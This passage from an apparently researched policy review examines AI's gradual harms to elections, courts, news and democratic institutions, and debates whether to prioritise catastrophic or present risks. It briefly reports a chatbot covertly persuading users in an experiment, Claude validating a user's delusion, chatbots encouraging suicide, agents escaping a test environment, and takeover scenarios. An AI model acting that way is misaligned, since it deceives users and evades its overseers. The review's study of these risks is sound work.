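A campaign could get around this by holding its conversations in the last week before a vote. It's also fairly remarkable that a single chat with a machine has any visible effect most of a year later.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

Participants in these experiments were all paid to discuss an assigned subject with a stranger or a machine. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to daily life. They built their own chatbot service, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and let them get used to it for a month before randomly dividing 3,160 people into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot looked for natural openings to argue against the user's view on universal basic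 income, a regular government payment to everyone. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In an imaginary referendum on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted 21 percent of the vote and the hidden campaign 1 percent, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

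The hidden arguments rarely reached people and had little effect when they did. The chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten people in the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Rarity only partly explains the weak result. After allowing for the people who never received an argument, the researchers put the effect at 0.068, less than a fifth of the open conversation's. Brevity may be another reason, because the chatbot spent a median of 54 words on the subject, against 212 in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many of these exchanges as others, but were no more persuaded. The group also rated its chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and was less willing to recommend it, which would matter to a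 company that tried this on its customers.

Timing may also explain part of the tenfold gap. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, but some of the hidden arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the topic within a day of that survey, the hidden campaign's effect was 0.099, nearly three times the overall figure. If the open conversation's effect faded as much as that of the chats in the ten-month follow-up, it would eventually fall to about 0.05.

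The experiment also covered one obscure issue and used a deliberately restrained instruction. A company could instead train a model to persuade, or give it a slight political slant on every subject. Velez and colleagues think outside auditors would detect a broad slant more easily, which seems right if such audits take place.

People rarely ask chatbots about elections. About 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8 percent of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election.

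Voters can also get AI's account of a candidate without opening a chatbot. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports a survey by a political consultants' foundation in which about 40 percent of voters had already received election details from an AI summary in their search results. If that figure is roughly right, the summaries reach several times more voters than election chats do, but none of the persuasion experiments tested the summaries.

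### Elections

Before the 2024 elections, people worried most about deepfakes, which are realistic but fabricated images and recordings of real people, but researchers found few of them. The Alan Turing Institute counted only 27 viral pieces of AI-generated content during that summer's British, French and EU elections, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections* (2024). In the United States, the News Literacy Project collected nearly 1,000 examples of misinformation about the presidential race and linked 6 percent of them to generative AI. Counts like these leave out whatever nobody reported. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* describes an archive of American examples that also contained little deception, but says researchers still had too little information.

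By the November 2026 midterms, AI had become an ordinary part of American campaign advertising. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, puts spending on AI-generated ads at more than 3,000 times the 2024 level and attributes 90 percent of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups. Some of the ads were crude fabrications, including one that showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America".

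The spending figures from the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, include ads that AI only enhanced, so an ad with a retouched background can count alongside one with a fake speech. The figures also rely on estimates of what each ad cost, and the project expects to miss uses of AI that its staff can't detect.

Javaid (2026) reported for NPR that *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won a Senate seat in Texas, and Republicans lost heavily up and down the ballot. This is reassuring but weak evidence that the ads failed. Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes, and a party can lose a midterm election for many reasons unrelated to its advertising.

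KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* reports on a Utah Valley University experiment in which deepfakes swayed opinion as effectively as real footage and viewers rated them at least as credible. This is compatible with the previous result because political ads of every kind have small effects, so a deepfake that works as well as a real attack ad may still not change many votes.

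Chatbots did reasonably well as a source of practical information about voting. Bode and Groome describe tests by Kevin Greene of Princeton, who asked chatbots about the time, place and manner of voting and about who was eligible. Most answers were accurate 92 to 95 percent of the time, though accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. An error rate of 5 to 8 percent is uncomfortable when the question is where to vote. Greene's figures don't show whether it leaves voters worse off, because they don't include how often voters would otherwise have been misinformed, by asking a neighbour or finding an old web page.

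The Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, tested chatbots on election falsehoods between February and August 2026. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about rigged machines and mass fraud, but most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a suspicious video is real may therefore get a confident wrong answer. The debunking is still a benefit. Across nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, a larger effect than the open conversation about basic income had.

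### Courts

The best-known AI error in court is the invented citation. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Lawyers kept making the mistake long after the first case became notorious, and legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions about such inventions had more than 500 entries by late 2025. We can't tell from the database how common the mistake is, because it covers only fabrications that a judge noticed and wrote about, and no one knows how many lawyers used AI without trouble.

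People without lawyers stand to gain the most from AI. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) discusses a draft paper by Shah and Levy, who found that the share of US federal filings by people representing themselves rose from 11 to 17 percent between 2020 and 2025. They also ran 1,600 such filings through a program that detects AI-written text, which flagged 1 percent of filings from 2023 and 18 percent by early 2026. Shah and Levy conclude that AI is driving the increase in people representing themselves.

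The Georgetown response disputes this. The rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT was available, and debt and economic hardship also push people into court without a lawyer. Between 2008 and 2012, after a financial crisis, the share climbed from 10 to 14 percent without chatbots. The detection software is another weak point, since the benchmark that Shah and Levy rely on did not include legal documents, and such tools wrongly flag people who write in a second language more often than others.

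Shah and Levy's own numbers also limit what AI can explain. If 18 percent of the filings by people without lawyers contain AI text, and those people account for 17 percent of all filings, then only about 3 percent of all filings are both. That is half of the six-point rise. Even if every one of those people would otherwise have stayed at home, something else must account for the rest. (Some people may have asked a chatbot for advice and then written the filing themselves, which no detector would find.)

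According to the Georgetown response, these litigants now lose 6 percent less often and settle 3 percent more often than before ChatGPT. This is evidence against the idea that AI has simply filled the courts with hopeless cases, though it doesn't prove that AI helped them.

Debt collection lawsuits would be a good place to look for a larger benefit. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that more than 70 percent of Americans sued over a debt lose because they never respond, although responding isn't complicated and many of the suits have no merit. New York offers a form with boxes to tick, but it asks defendants whether they wish to invoke "laches", a defence based on unreasonable delay. A chatbot can explain this in a sentence. But rules against practising law without a licence may deter organisations from offering such a tool. The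 companies that file these suits in bulk can use AI too, and if they file many more, defendants as a group could end up no better off.

### News, research and public administration

In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the largest test of how chatbots handle the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of them. The most common problem was faulty sourcing, which affected 31 percent of the answers, while 20 percent had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated facts.

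The models in that test are well over a year old, so the figures probably overstate the error rate of current ones. The broadcasters also didn't test newspaper articles or their own bulletins the same way. Without that comparison, the study can't show how much worse informed someone becomes by switching from those sources to AI models, though few people would expect a public broadcaster to get major facts wrong in a fifth of its stories.

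The press also faces deliberate deception. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian attempt to place almost 100 fabricated stories by seven imaginary reporters in small and medium-sized outlets, as Ahmed describes. Legitimate outlets had published some of them. The case shows that editors can fall for AI-written copy, but not how often they do.

Scientific peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers before publication, allows a cleaner before-and-after comparison. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang and colleagues (2024) looked for words that chatbots favour in reviews written for four AI conferences. They estimated that chatbots had written or substantially changed between 6.5 and 16.9 percent of the text in reviews submitted after ChatGPT appeared. They found no similar change in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals. Their method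 estimates the total without labelling any individual review as AI-written, so it avoids some of the unfairness of detection software. But they measured the amount of AI text in the reviews, not the quality of the reviews, which might improve when a reviewer uses a chatbot to tidy up her notes.

It is also unclear whether AI has made public comments more or less useful, although the 42 million US federal comments described earlier show that agencies still copy wording from the public.

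Automated benefit decisions have left the clearest records of harm, because each wrong decision affects an identifiable person and a specific sum. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran until 2019, the government spread people's yearly income evenly over the year and demanded repayment when the result didn't match the income they had reported every two weeks. Anyone with irregular work could appear to have been overpaid. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about A$721 million on 470,000 debts. Robodebt used simple arithmetic on a huge scale, not AI in the modern sense. It shows that a government can do this kind of damage for years before admitting the mistake, and an AI system with a similar flaw would be harder to check by hand.

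AI can also help people govern themselves. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that reads a small group's opinions on a divisive question and drafts a statement the whole group might accept. Members criticise the draft and the system revises it. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in the UK, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

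This preference is modest, and the mediators were other participants, so a professional might have done better. But such a system would be most useful for mediating thousands of small groups at once, which a professional can't do. The experiments didn't connect the groups to anyone with the power to act on what they agreed, so it is unclear whether the method would improve an actual decision.

### Dependence on chatbots

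In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), two of them at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with AI from one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to believe false things about the world, hand their moral judgments to the AI, or let it make personal decisions for them. They used Claude models to sort the conversations so that no researcher had to read people's private chats.

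Serious cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for "reality distortion", appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. An example is Claude confirming a user's belief that a network of agents was following him. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of one of the three problems, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software, which made up around 40 percent of all use.

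If a chatbot service has 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076 percent means 76,000 severe cases a day, or nearly 28 million a year, though some people would have more than one. If the cases were spread evenly and everyone had one conversation a day, about a quarter of users would have at least one severe case in a year. The cases probably cluster among people who are already in difficulty and repeatedly return to the same beliefs, so fewer people would be affected, but much more seriously.

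The estimate is also sensitive to mistakes by the classifier, the model that sorted the conversations. At a rate of 0.076 percent, it would have flagged about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations as severe. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, about 750 of the 1,140 would be false alarms. In tests, it came within one severity level of the human rating over 95 percent of the time. This is good enough for most purposes, but an error of one level could still count a moderate case as severe, or the reverse.

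Sharma and colleagues call most of what they measured potential harm, because one transcript rarely shows what the user did next. In 0.048 percent of conversations, they found signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it. Other users regretted sending messages that Claude had written, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The real numbers may well be higher, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't necessarily go back and tell it.

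Two other findings suggest that the problem may not correct itself. Among conversations that users submitted as feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, and the kind of people who send feedback may have changed. Users also rated these conversations more favorably than average, so training on their ratings could reinforce the sycophancy described earlier.

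### From individuals to institutions

None of these results shows that AI has weakened an institution, and adding up the effects on individuals won't show it either. Two rival campaigns with equally persuasive chatbots could change many minds without changing the result of an election. A public comment process can also stop working even though AI hasn't changed the mind of anyone who wrote in. The weak effect of hidden persuasion is reassuring about that particular risk, but we can infer very little from it about overloaded agencies or courts.

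The experiments also compare one use of AI with another. In the eight-week study, the comparison group used an ordinary chatbot throughout. In the contest with the debaters, the comparison group chatted with GPT-4o about something other than politics. Both are sensible ways to isolate the effect of persuasion, but neither can measure how years of ordinary chatbot use have affected everybody, including the comparison groups.

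Showing that AI has damaged a court or an agency requires knowing how well the institution worked before AI and how similar institutions fared without it. Records from before AI often don't exist, because few institutions measured what people now fear losing, such as whether a public comment reflects what its sender thinks. Similar institutions that don't use AI are getting harder to find as it spreads. The federal courts, however, had counted people without lawyers for years, so when that number rose recently, critics could point to a similar rise after 2008 and question whether AI had caused the new one.

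Where institutions adopt AI at different times, researchers can still compare early adopters with late ones, as long as someone starts keeping records before the late ones adopt it. Even a small survey would help. If the South Coast air district had also checked with the supposed senders after a letter-writing campaign ten years earlier, it would have some idea whether three denials in five replies were unusual.

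## How gradual harms could break the social contract or end in catastrophe

People who dislike an agency's decision can usually vote, sue, strike or protest. The most serious arguments about gradual harm concern what would happen if these responses stopped working. These arguments start from the social contract, in which citizens supply work, taxes and consent, and the state is accountable to them in return.

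### Why states answer to citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments listen to people partly because they can't function without them, and that this dependence may matter more than elections and courts. A state needs workers to run its economy and offices, taxpayers to fund it and soldiers to defend it. Rulers who wanted men and money had to offer something in exchange, which is how the sociologist Charles Tilly explained the growth of responsive government. Even a dictator needs police officers to follow orders, which they sometimes refuse to do.

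The main evidence about what happens when this dependence weakens comes from rentier states, countries whose governments get most of their income from oil or another natural resource. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite a large literature linking such income with weaker democratic accountability. The usual explanation is that a government that hardly taxes its people has little need to bargain with them, and can use the resource income to keep the army and the elite loyal.

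But ordinary people fare much better in some oil states than in others. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they faced a credible threat of revolt. So people can have some leverage over a government that doesn't need their taxes if it has reason to fear a revolt.

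### What AI would change

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove both the need and the fear. In their scenario, companies, public agencies and individuals each hand work to AI because it is cheaper or better, and those who hold back lose out to those who adopt it. This happens without any AI system rebelling or any sudden leap in capability.

AI would affect the state through taxes, the security forces and the law. If AI does most of the work, most tax revenue would come from AI profits instead of wages. Automated surveillance and weapons would let a government suppress protest without asking soldiers to fire on their neighbours. If AI drafts and interprets legislation, the law may become too complicated for people to use without AI's help.

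Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people are comfortable and perhaps richer than ever, but have less and less say in what the economy produces or the state does. In the extreme one, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

A related argument, known as the "intelligence curse", is that AI could weaken governments' financial reasons to invest in people. Governments pay for schools partly because educated people earn more and so pay more tax. If a few AI companies supplied most of the revenue, the state would have less financial reason to employ human teachers, though parents might still want them. Rich countries are a long way from this. In 2022 corporate taxes of every kind made up about 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. By comparison, oil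 supplies about three quarters of Saudi Arabia's revenue.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that AI could weaken citizens' economic, ideological, military and political power all at once, while governments could come to depend on the companies that supply the AI. They take these four kinds of social power from the sociologist Michael Mann. In the past, people who lost one kind could often fall back on another. When a rich elite captured the government, for example, mass movements and the threat of unrest could restore some balance.

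They say this does not require AI to replace human work completely. But the four areas are moving at very different speeds, and they describe autonomous weapons as largely still in development. So the older fallbacks remain for now, and armies in particular still need recruits.

Carvalho (2025), at the University of Oxford, explores a much worse outcome, which he presents as a tail risk (unlikely but extremely damaging). In his scenario, human-level AI concentrates the world economy, breaks democratic institutions and damages the social fabric so badly that people's own productivity collapses. He thinks the closest precedent is what colonialism did to indigenous cultures.

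### How economy, culture and state could weaken one another

A natural reply is that the parts of a society keep one another in check. States regulate markets, and public opinion restrains states. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the same connections can carry damage. The tobacco industry, for instance, used its money for decades to influence both legislation and public attitudes. An imaginary country shows how the damage might spread:

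1. An insurer replaces its claims staff with AI because its rivals have done so and cut their prices. Other industries follow. Wages, which have made up around 60 percent of US national income for over a century, shrink as a share of the economy. Households have less to spend, so businesses have less reason to make what they want.
2. Tax revenue shifts from wages to the profits of AI companies. Ministers become more careful not to upset these companies, which also have more money for lobbying.
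3. The government taxes the profits and pays every citizen an income. This prevents poverty, but the state used to depend on its taxpayers, and now the people depend on the state.
4. People get more of their news, advice and company from AI. Voters worry about manipulation and ask the government to regulate what AI tells them, which gives officials more control over what the public hears.
5. Citizens who want to change any of this now have less money, fewer independent sources of information and no work to withhold in a strike.

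Kulveit and colleagues call the third step a shifted burden, because the remedy for one problem relies more heavily on an institution that is also under pressure. This is the most original part of their argument, since many people's first answer to mass unemployment is a basic income.

The chain can break at several points. If citizens own much of the AI industry, through pension funds or a public investment fund, profits reach them without government approval. The fourth step also depends on AI being good at changing people's beliefs in everyday use, and the eight-week experiment with hidden persuasion found little effect. The damage could also shrink at each step and die out, rather than grow as it moves from one part of society to the next.

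### Where the oil comparison may not hold

Norway is the standard counterexample to the oil argument. It was a stable democracy with an honest and capable civil service before it found oil, and it now holds more than $1.7 trillion in a public fund. Many rich democracies would receive AI wealth with institutions more like Norway's than Equatorial Guinea's. However, Norway's government has always needed Norwegians to staff its hospitals, pay its taxes and serve in its army. So although Norway's democracy survived oil wealth, we can't infer that a similar democracy would survive AI wealth if people's work also lost its value.

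Oil states and AI companies also have different customers. An oil state sells abroad and gets paid even if its own people are poor. AI companies sell largely to businesses that ultimately serve ordinary consumers, so mass unemployment would hurt their sales. This dependence on consumers would protect people only until companies and governments bought mainly from one another.

Pensioners are a harder case for the theory. They do little paid work, armies don't recruit them, and many receive more from the state than they pay in. Yet politicians court them because they vote. If votes alone can give pensioners influence, a whole population living on a public income might keep its influence too.

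A defender of the theory could answer that pensioners live among workers, soldiers and officials who would refuse to help a government cancel an election. That seems right, but it means that a government's reliance on its security forces matters more than its reliance on taxes. A government that no longer needed taxpayers but still relied on human soldiers and police would face many of the limits it faces today. The argument is therefore much stronger for a state that has automated its army and police than for one that has automated only its office work.

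### Workers' leverage so far

If AI were already weakening citizens' economic position, the effect should appear in jobs and wages. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) covers a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US. The report found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than expected from the pre-pandemic trend. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Employers had mostly hired fewer people rather than laying workers off, and the report lists AI as a possible cause.

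A slowdown in hiring is easy to miss because nobody is laid off. It also gives workers little bargaining power, since people who were never hired can't strike. But the size of the gap depends on the trend the researchers extended, and AI is not the only possible explanation. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, and many companies had hired heavily just before then.

*White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that job openings rose in October 2026 in the fields most exposed to AI, led by finance and professional services. The openings rate for the whole economy reached 4.6 percent, up from a low of 4 percent in December 2025. Hiring and layoff rates held steady, however, so the extra openings had not yet led to more jobs. *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* (Hale, 2026) describes a report concluding that AI is not the main or only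 cause of unemployment among recent graduates.

AI's harm to workers may be easier to see in wages than in employment. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) used data on 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 to compare those in which people use Claude heavily with the rest, before and after ChatGPT's release. They found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth in the heavily exposed occupations fell by 6.7 percent after 2023. It fell by 10.7 percent for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and did not change significantly for top earners. Edlich and Slok estimate the total loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

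They think companies keep the gains from AI and hold down pay instead of cutting staff. This roughly fits the social contract argument, because workers keep their jobs but lose bargaining power. Low earners' pay rose unusually fast during the labour shortages of 2021 and 2022, so part of its later slowdown may be a return to normal.

*Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), from the consultancy McKinsey, gives a less gloomy forecast, in which the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. About 11 million workers (range 6 to 16 million) might have to change occupation. Only one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining, and about 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential. If the forecast is right, workers as a whole would keep their economic importance, but many would go through several bad years.

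None of these figures comes close to showing disempowerment, but steady employment isn't strong evidence against it either. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise early in automation, because people are still needed for the remaining tasks, and then collapse before automation is complete. They suggest also tracking measures such as AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, which would give earlier warning than the unemployment rate.

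### From accumulated harm to catastrophe

A country could have weak unions, low wages and a careless government for decades without anything people would call a catastrophe. Two philosophers have tried to explain how slow harms could still end in extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. Decisive risk is the familiar picture, in which an abrupt, very large event, typically caused by a superintelligent system with the wrong goal, destroys humanity or permanently cripples it. In accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

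In her example, set in 2040, slow harms determine whether the world can survive a sudden shock. By then AI has spread manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and distrust, unsettled the economy and eroded people's rights. A cyberattack cuts the power on three continents, and already unstable markets crash. After years of disinformation, people don't believe official instructions, so riots spread, governments turn inwards and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

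This differs from the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which requires neither a trigger nor a crash. It could unfold during an economic boom, so a government that watched only for signs of breakdown would miss it.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and gives Covid-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. Covid does show how fast a crisis can spread, but it is a poor example of permanent collapse because most economies and governments recovered within a few years.

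Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides a similar argument into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, these harms together will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and the total damage will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. He argues only that this is plausible enough to investigate. He also assumes that no single actor dominates the world at the start, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI has limitless ambitions, so his argument doesn't rely on the takeover scenario.

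The second claim depends mainly on how one harm can leave a society less able to deal with others. Inequality can cause unrest, which weakens the state. Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and patience, as Covid did in Britain's hospitals. Rich people can buy protection from many of the effects and may see little reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what has gone wrong.

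As a hypothetical example, suppose a country can repair 10 units of damage a year, while cyberattacks cause 8 units and disinformation causes 6. The country could fully repair the damage from either one alone, but together they leave 4 units unrepaired at the end of the first year. Suppose also that each unrepaired unit reduces the next year's repairs by a quarter of a unit, because damaged institutions work less well. The government then passes a reform that adds 8 units of repair a year, either in the third year or in the sixth.

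| Damage left at the end of the year (illustrative) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair capacity stays at 10 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| Damage weakens repair, no reform | 4 | 9 | 15 | 23 | 33 | 45 |
| Damage weakens repair, reform from year 3 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Damage weakens repair, reform from year 6 | 4 | 9 | 15 | 23 | 33 | 37 |

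With these numbers, the reform clears the damage only if it comes before the damage reaches 16 units. At that level, the reformed country can repair exactly the 14 units that arrive each year. If damage did not weaken repair, the same reform would eventually work whenever it came.

Kasirzadeh's scenario requires the harms to combine and reduce resilience, correction to come too late, and a trigger to occur. Bales's argument also requires the harms to combine, and weakened resilience is his main reason for expecting them to. Gradual disempowerment can happen while public services run better than ever, but only if the economy, culture and state reinforce one another and people fail to reverse the trend. No one has measured how strongly AI harms combine in any country or how much they weaken a country's ability to repair the damage, so none of these arguments yields a probability.

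Bales describes three ways a polycrisis could end. A few people or states might gain lasting, near-total power. Competition might push everyone to delegate decisions to AI until nobody was in control. Or an AI might seize control more easily than it could in a healthy society, because people had already given it power and could no longer organise against it.

### Whether people would change course

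All these arguments are weakest on whether society would correct course. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Their scenarios contain feedback that worsens the slide but none that slows it. He objects that people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over new technology, and that these responses have reversed many trends in the past.

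Bales accepts part of this in his footnotes. A dramatic AI accident, for example, might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. He sets such cases aside because he is studying how things could go badly wrong. That is a reasonable way to look for dangers, but it provides little evidence of how likely they are.

Taiwan's response to fake advertisements is a real example of correction. In 2024, advertisements that used AI to impersonate public figures were spreading on social media. The government brought together 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online discussion rooms, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that the resulting law passed with support from several parties and made platforms liable for such advertisements, and that impersonation advertisements fell by 94 percent within a year.

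Fake advertisements, though, are easy to oppose because everyone can see them and hardly anyone will defend them in public. Replacing workers with AI is harder to oppose because it makes money for powerful companies and often gives customers better service. Kulveit and colleagues expect restraint to fail under competition, since a country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't. This may be too pessimistic. Rich countries have kept minimum wages, public pensions and limits on working hours for generations, even though these protections cost money and competitors could undercut countries that have them. But workers in those countries could strike for such protections, and AI might take away that leverage.

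Jedlička concludes that the greatest disruption may come from how people react to the expectation of advanced AI, before it arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who fear that a sound bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Workers who expect AI to replace them might strike while they still can. This could win them a share of the profits or prompt their employer to automate sooner.

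## Which harms should come first

Governments have to divide money, staff and legislative time between sudden and gradual harms before anyone settles these arguments. Some writers want them to concentrate on preventing a catastrophe, others want them to deal first with harms people already suffer, and a third group thinks this is a false choice. Much of the disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is, how far extra work would reduce that risk, and how much weak institutions add to it.

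### The case for catastrophe first

In January 2026 a research project asked experts how societies could become more resilient to AI. Krueger (2026), in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, objected that the questions assumed people would still exist. He argues that human extinction would make all other work on resilience meaningless. Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, expects AI to surpass human intelligence in all areas in roughly five years unless something changes. He thinks extinction or complete disempowerment could be more likely than not, and he wants an international ban on developing more powerful systems.

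Extinction is permanent. It would kill everyone alive, prevent later generations from being born, and leave nobody to learn from it. Engineers made flying safe largely by investigating crashes and changing the next aircraft, and regulators usually learn in a similar way. If the first serious loss of control over AI could cause extinction, regulators have to act on forecasts and warning signs instead. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that a wait-and-see approach could delay restrictions on dangerous technology until far too late.

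Short timelines strengthen the case for putting catastrophic risk first. If Krueger's five-year estimate is about right, a legislature that spends two of those years on deepfakes will have used up much of its time to prevent a catastrophe, whereas it could still repair the courts in 2035.

Another argument for putting catastrophe first comes from people who want less AI regulation of any kind. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation Needs a Light Touch* holds that existing laws, agencies and courts already address actual harms, for example through contract law and consumer protection. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to direct scarce new effort at catastrophe, which no court could put right afterwards. But the claim is only partly right, since nobody can sue over a public comment process that has stopped working. The centre also doesn't want new rules for speculative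 risks, so its position only partly supports putting catastrophe first.

The case can be made with less confidence than Krueger's. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that urgent research and precautions are justified if there is even a 1 percent chance that, within a decade, people will develop a technology that humanity might not survive.

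That makes AI risk a priority, but not the top one. One commenter replied that even at 1 percent, safety work must also be neglected and tractable (likely to make progress), and that it was neither. The commenter argued that companies, governments and universities were already working on it, and that nobody could study a technology that didn't exist. The objection about tractability has become less convincing since OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment.

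The commenter's test is common among people who put catastrophe first. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd recommends looking for problems that are big, solvable and neglected, because an extra person can achieve the most on them. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts risks from advanced AI at the top. Its examples are humans losing control of autonomous systems, and dictators or others using AI to concentrate power.

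The second of those is a political harm, and it could arrive slowly. Krueger also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Many people who put catastrophe first therefore worry about institutions too, but they give low priority to damage they expect a surviving society to repair.

### The case for present harms first

Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, lists harms that require no forecast. He blames the US military's over-reliance on AI targeting for the bombing of an elementary school in Iran that killed more than 100 children. He also cites chatbots that encouraged people to kill themselves, and an allegation that the insurer UnitedHealth used an error-prone model to deny claims. Grossman accepts that existential risk deserves some attention. But he thinks apocalyptic scenarios are a useful distraction for people who oppose proven ways of regulating technology. (The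 school bombing was sudden, and its death toll alone would exceed California's threshold for a catastrophe, so present harms aren't all small or slow.)

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made a longer version of the case in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, soon after the 2023 extinction statement. They accept that a superintelligent AI could in principle kill everyone, but they list steps that would have to come first. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and raw materials, and could do without them only if somebody had automated everything from mines to power plants. It could kill on a huge scale if governments gave it control of weapons of mass destruction. Each step would take time and be visible, so people could intervene.

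They also compare the argument from extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, however unlikely it is. An infinite harm multiplied by any chance above zero is still infinite, so this reasoning would put a remote risk ahead of every ordinary one. They point out that societies don't behave like that. Governments spend relatively little on preventing an asteroid strike, even though one could wipe out humanity.

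The asteroid is a poor comparison because scientists can estimate the danger from records of past impacts, and there is no such record for AI. The last impact known to have caused a mass extinction was 66 million years ago. The case for prioritizing catastrophic risk also doesn't depend on infinite stakes. A 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations. *Big bang, low bar* makes a similar argument against a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". When the possible harm is that large, people need less evidence before they take it seriously.

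*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, criticizes longtermism, which it defines as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. It says longtermists treat superintelligence as inevitable and plan everything else around it, although a society could decide what kinds of AI it wants. It also objects to multiplying estimates of AI risk by trillions of future lives. People can measure the odds of a coin toss by tossing the coin many times, but estimates of AI risk are expert opinions about something unprecedented, and the multiplication makes them look more precise than they are.

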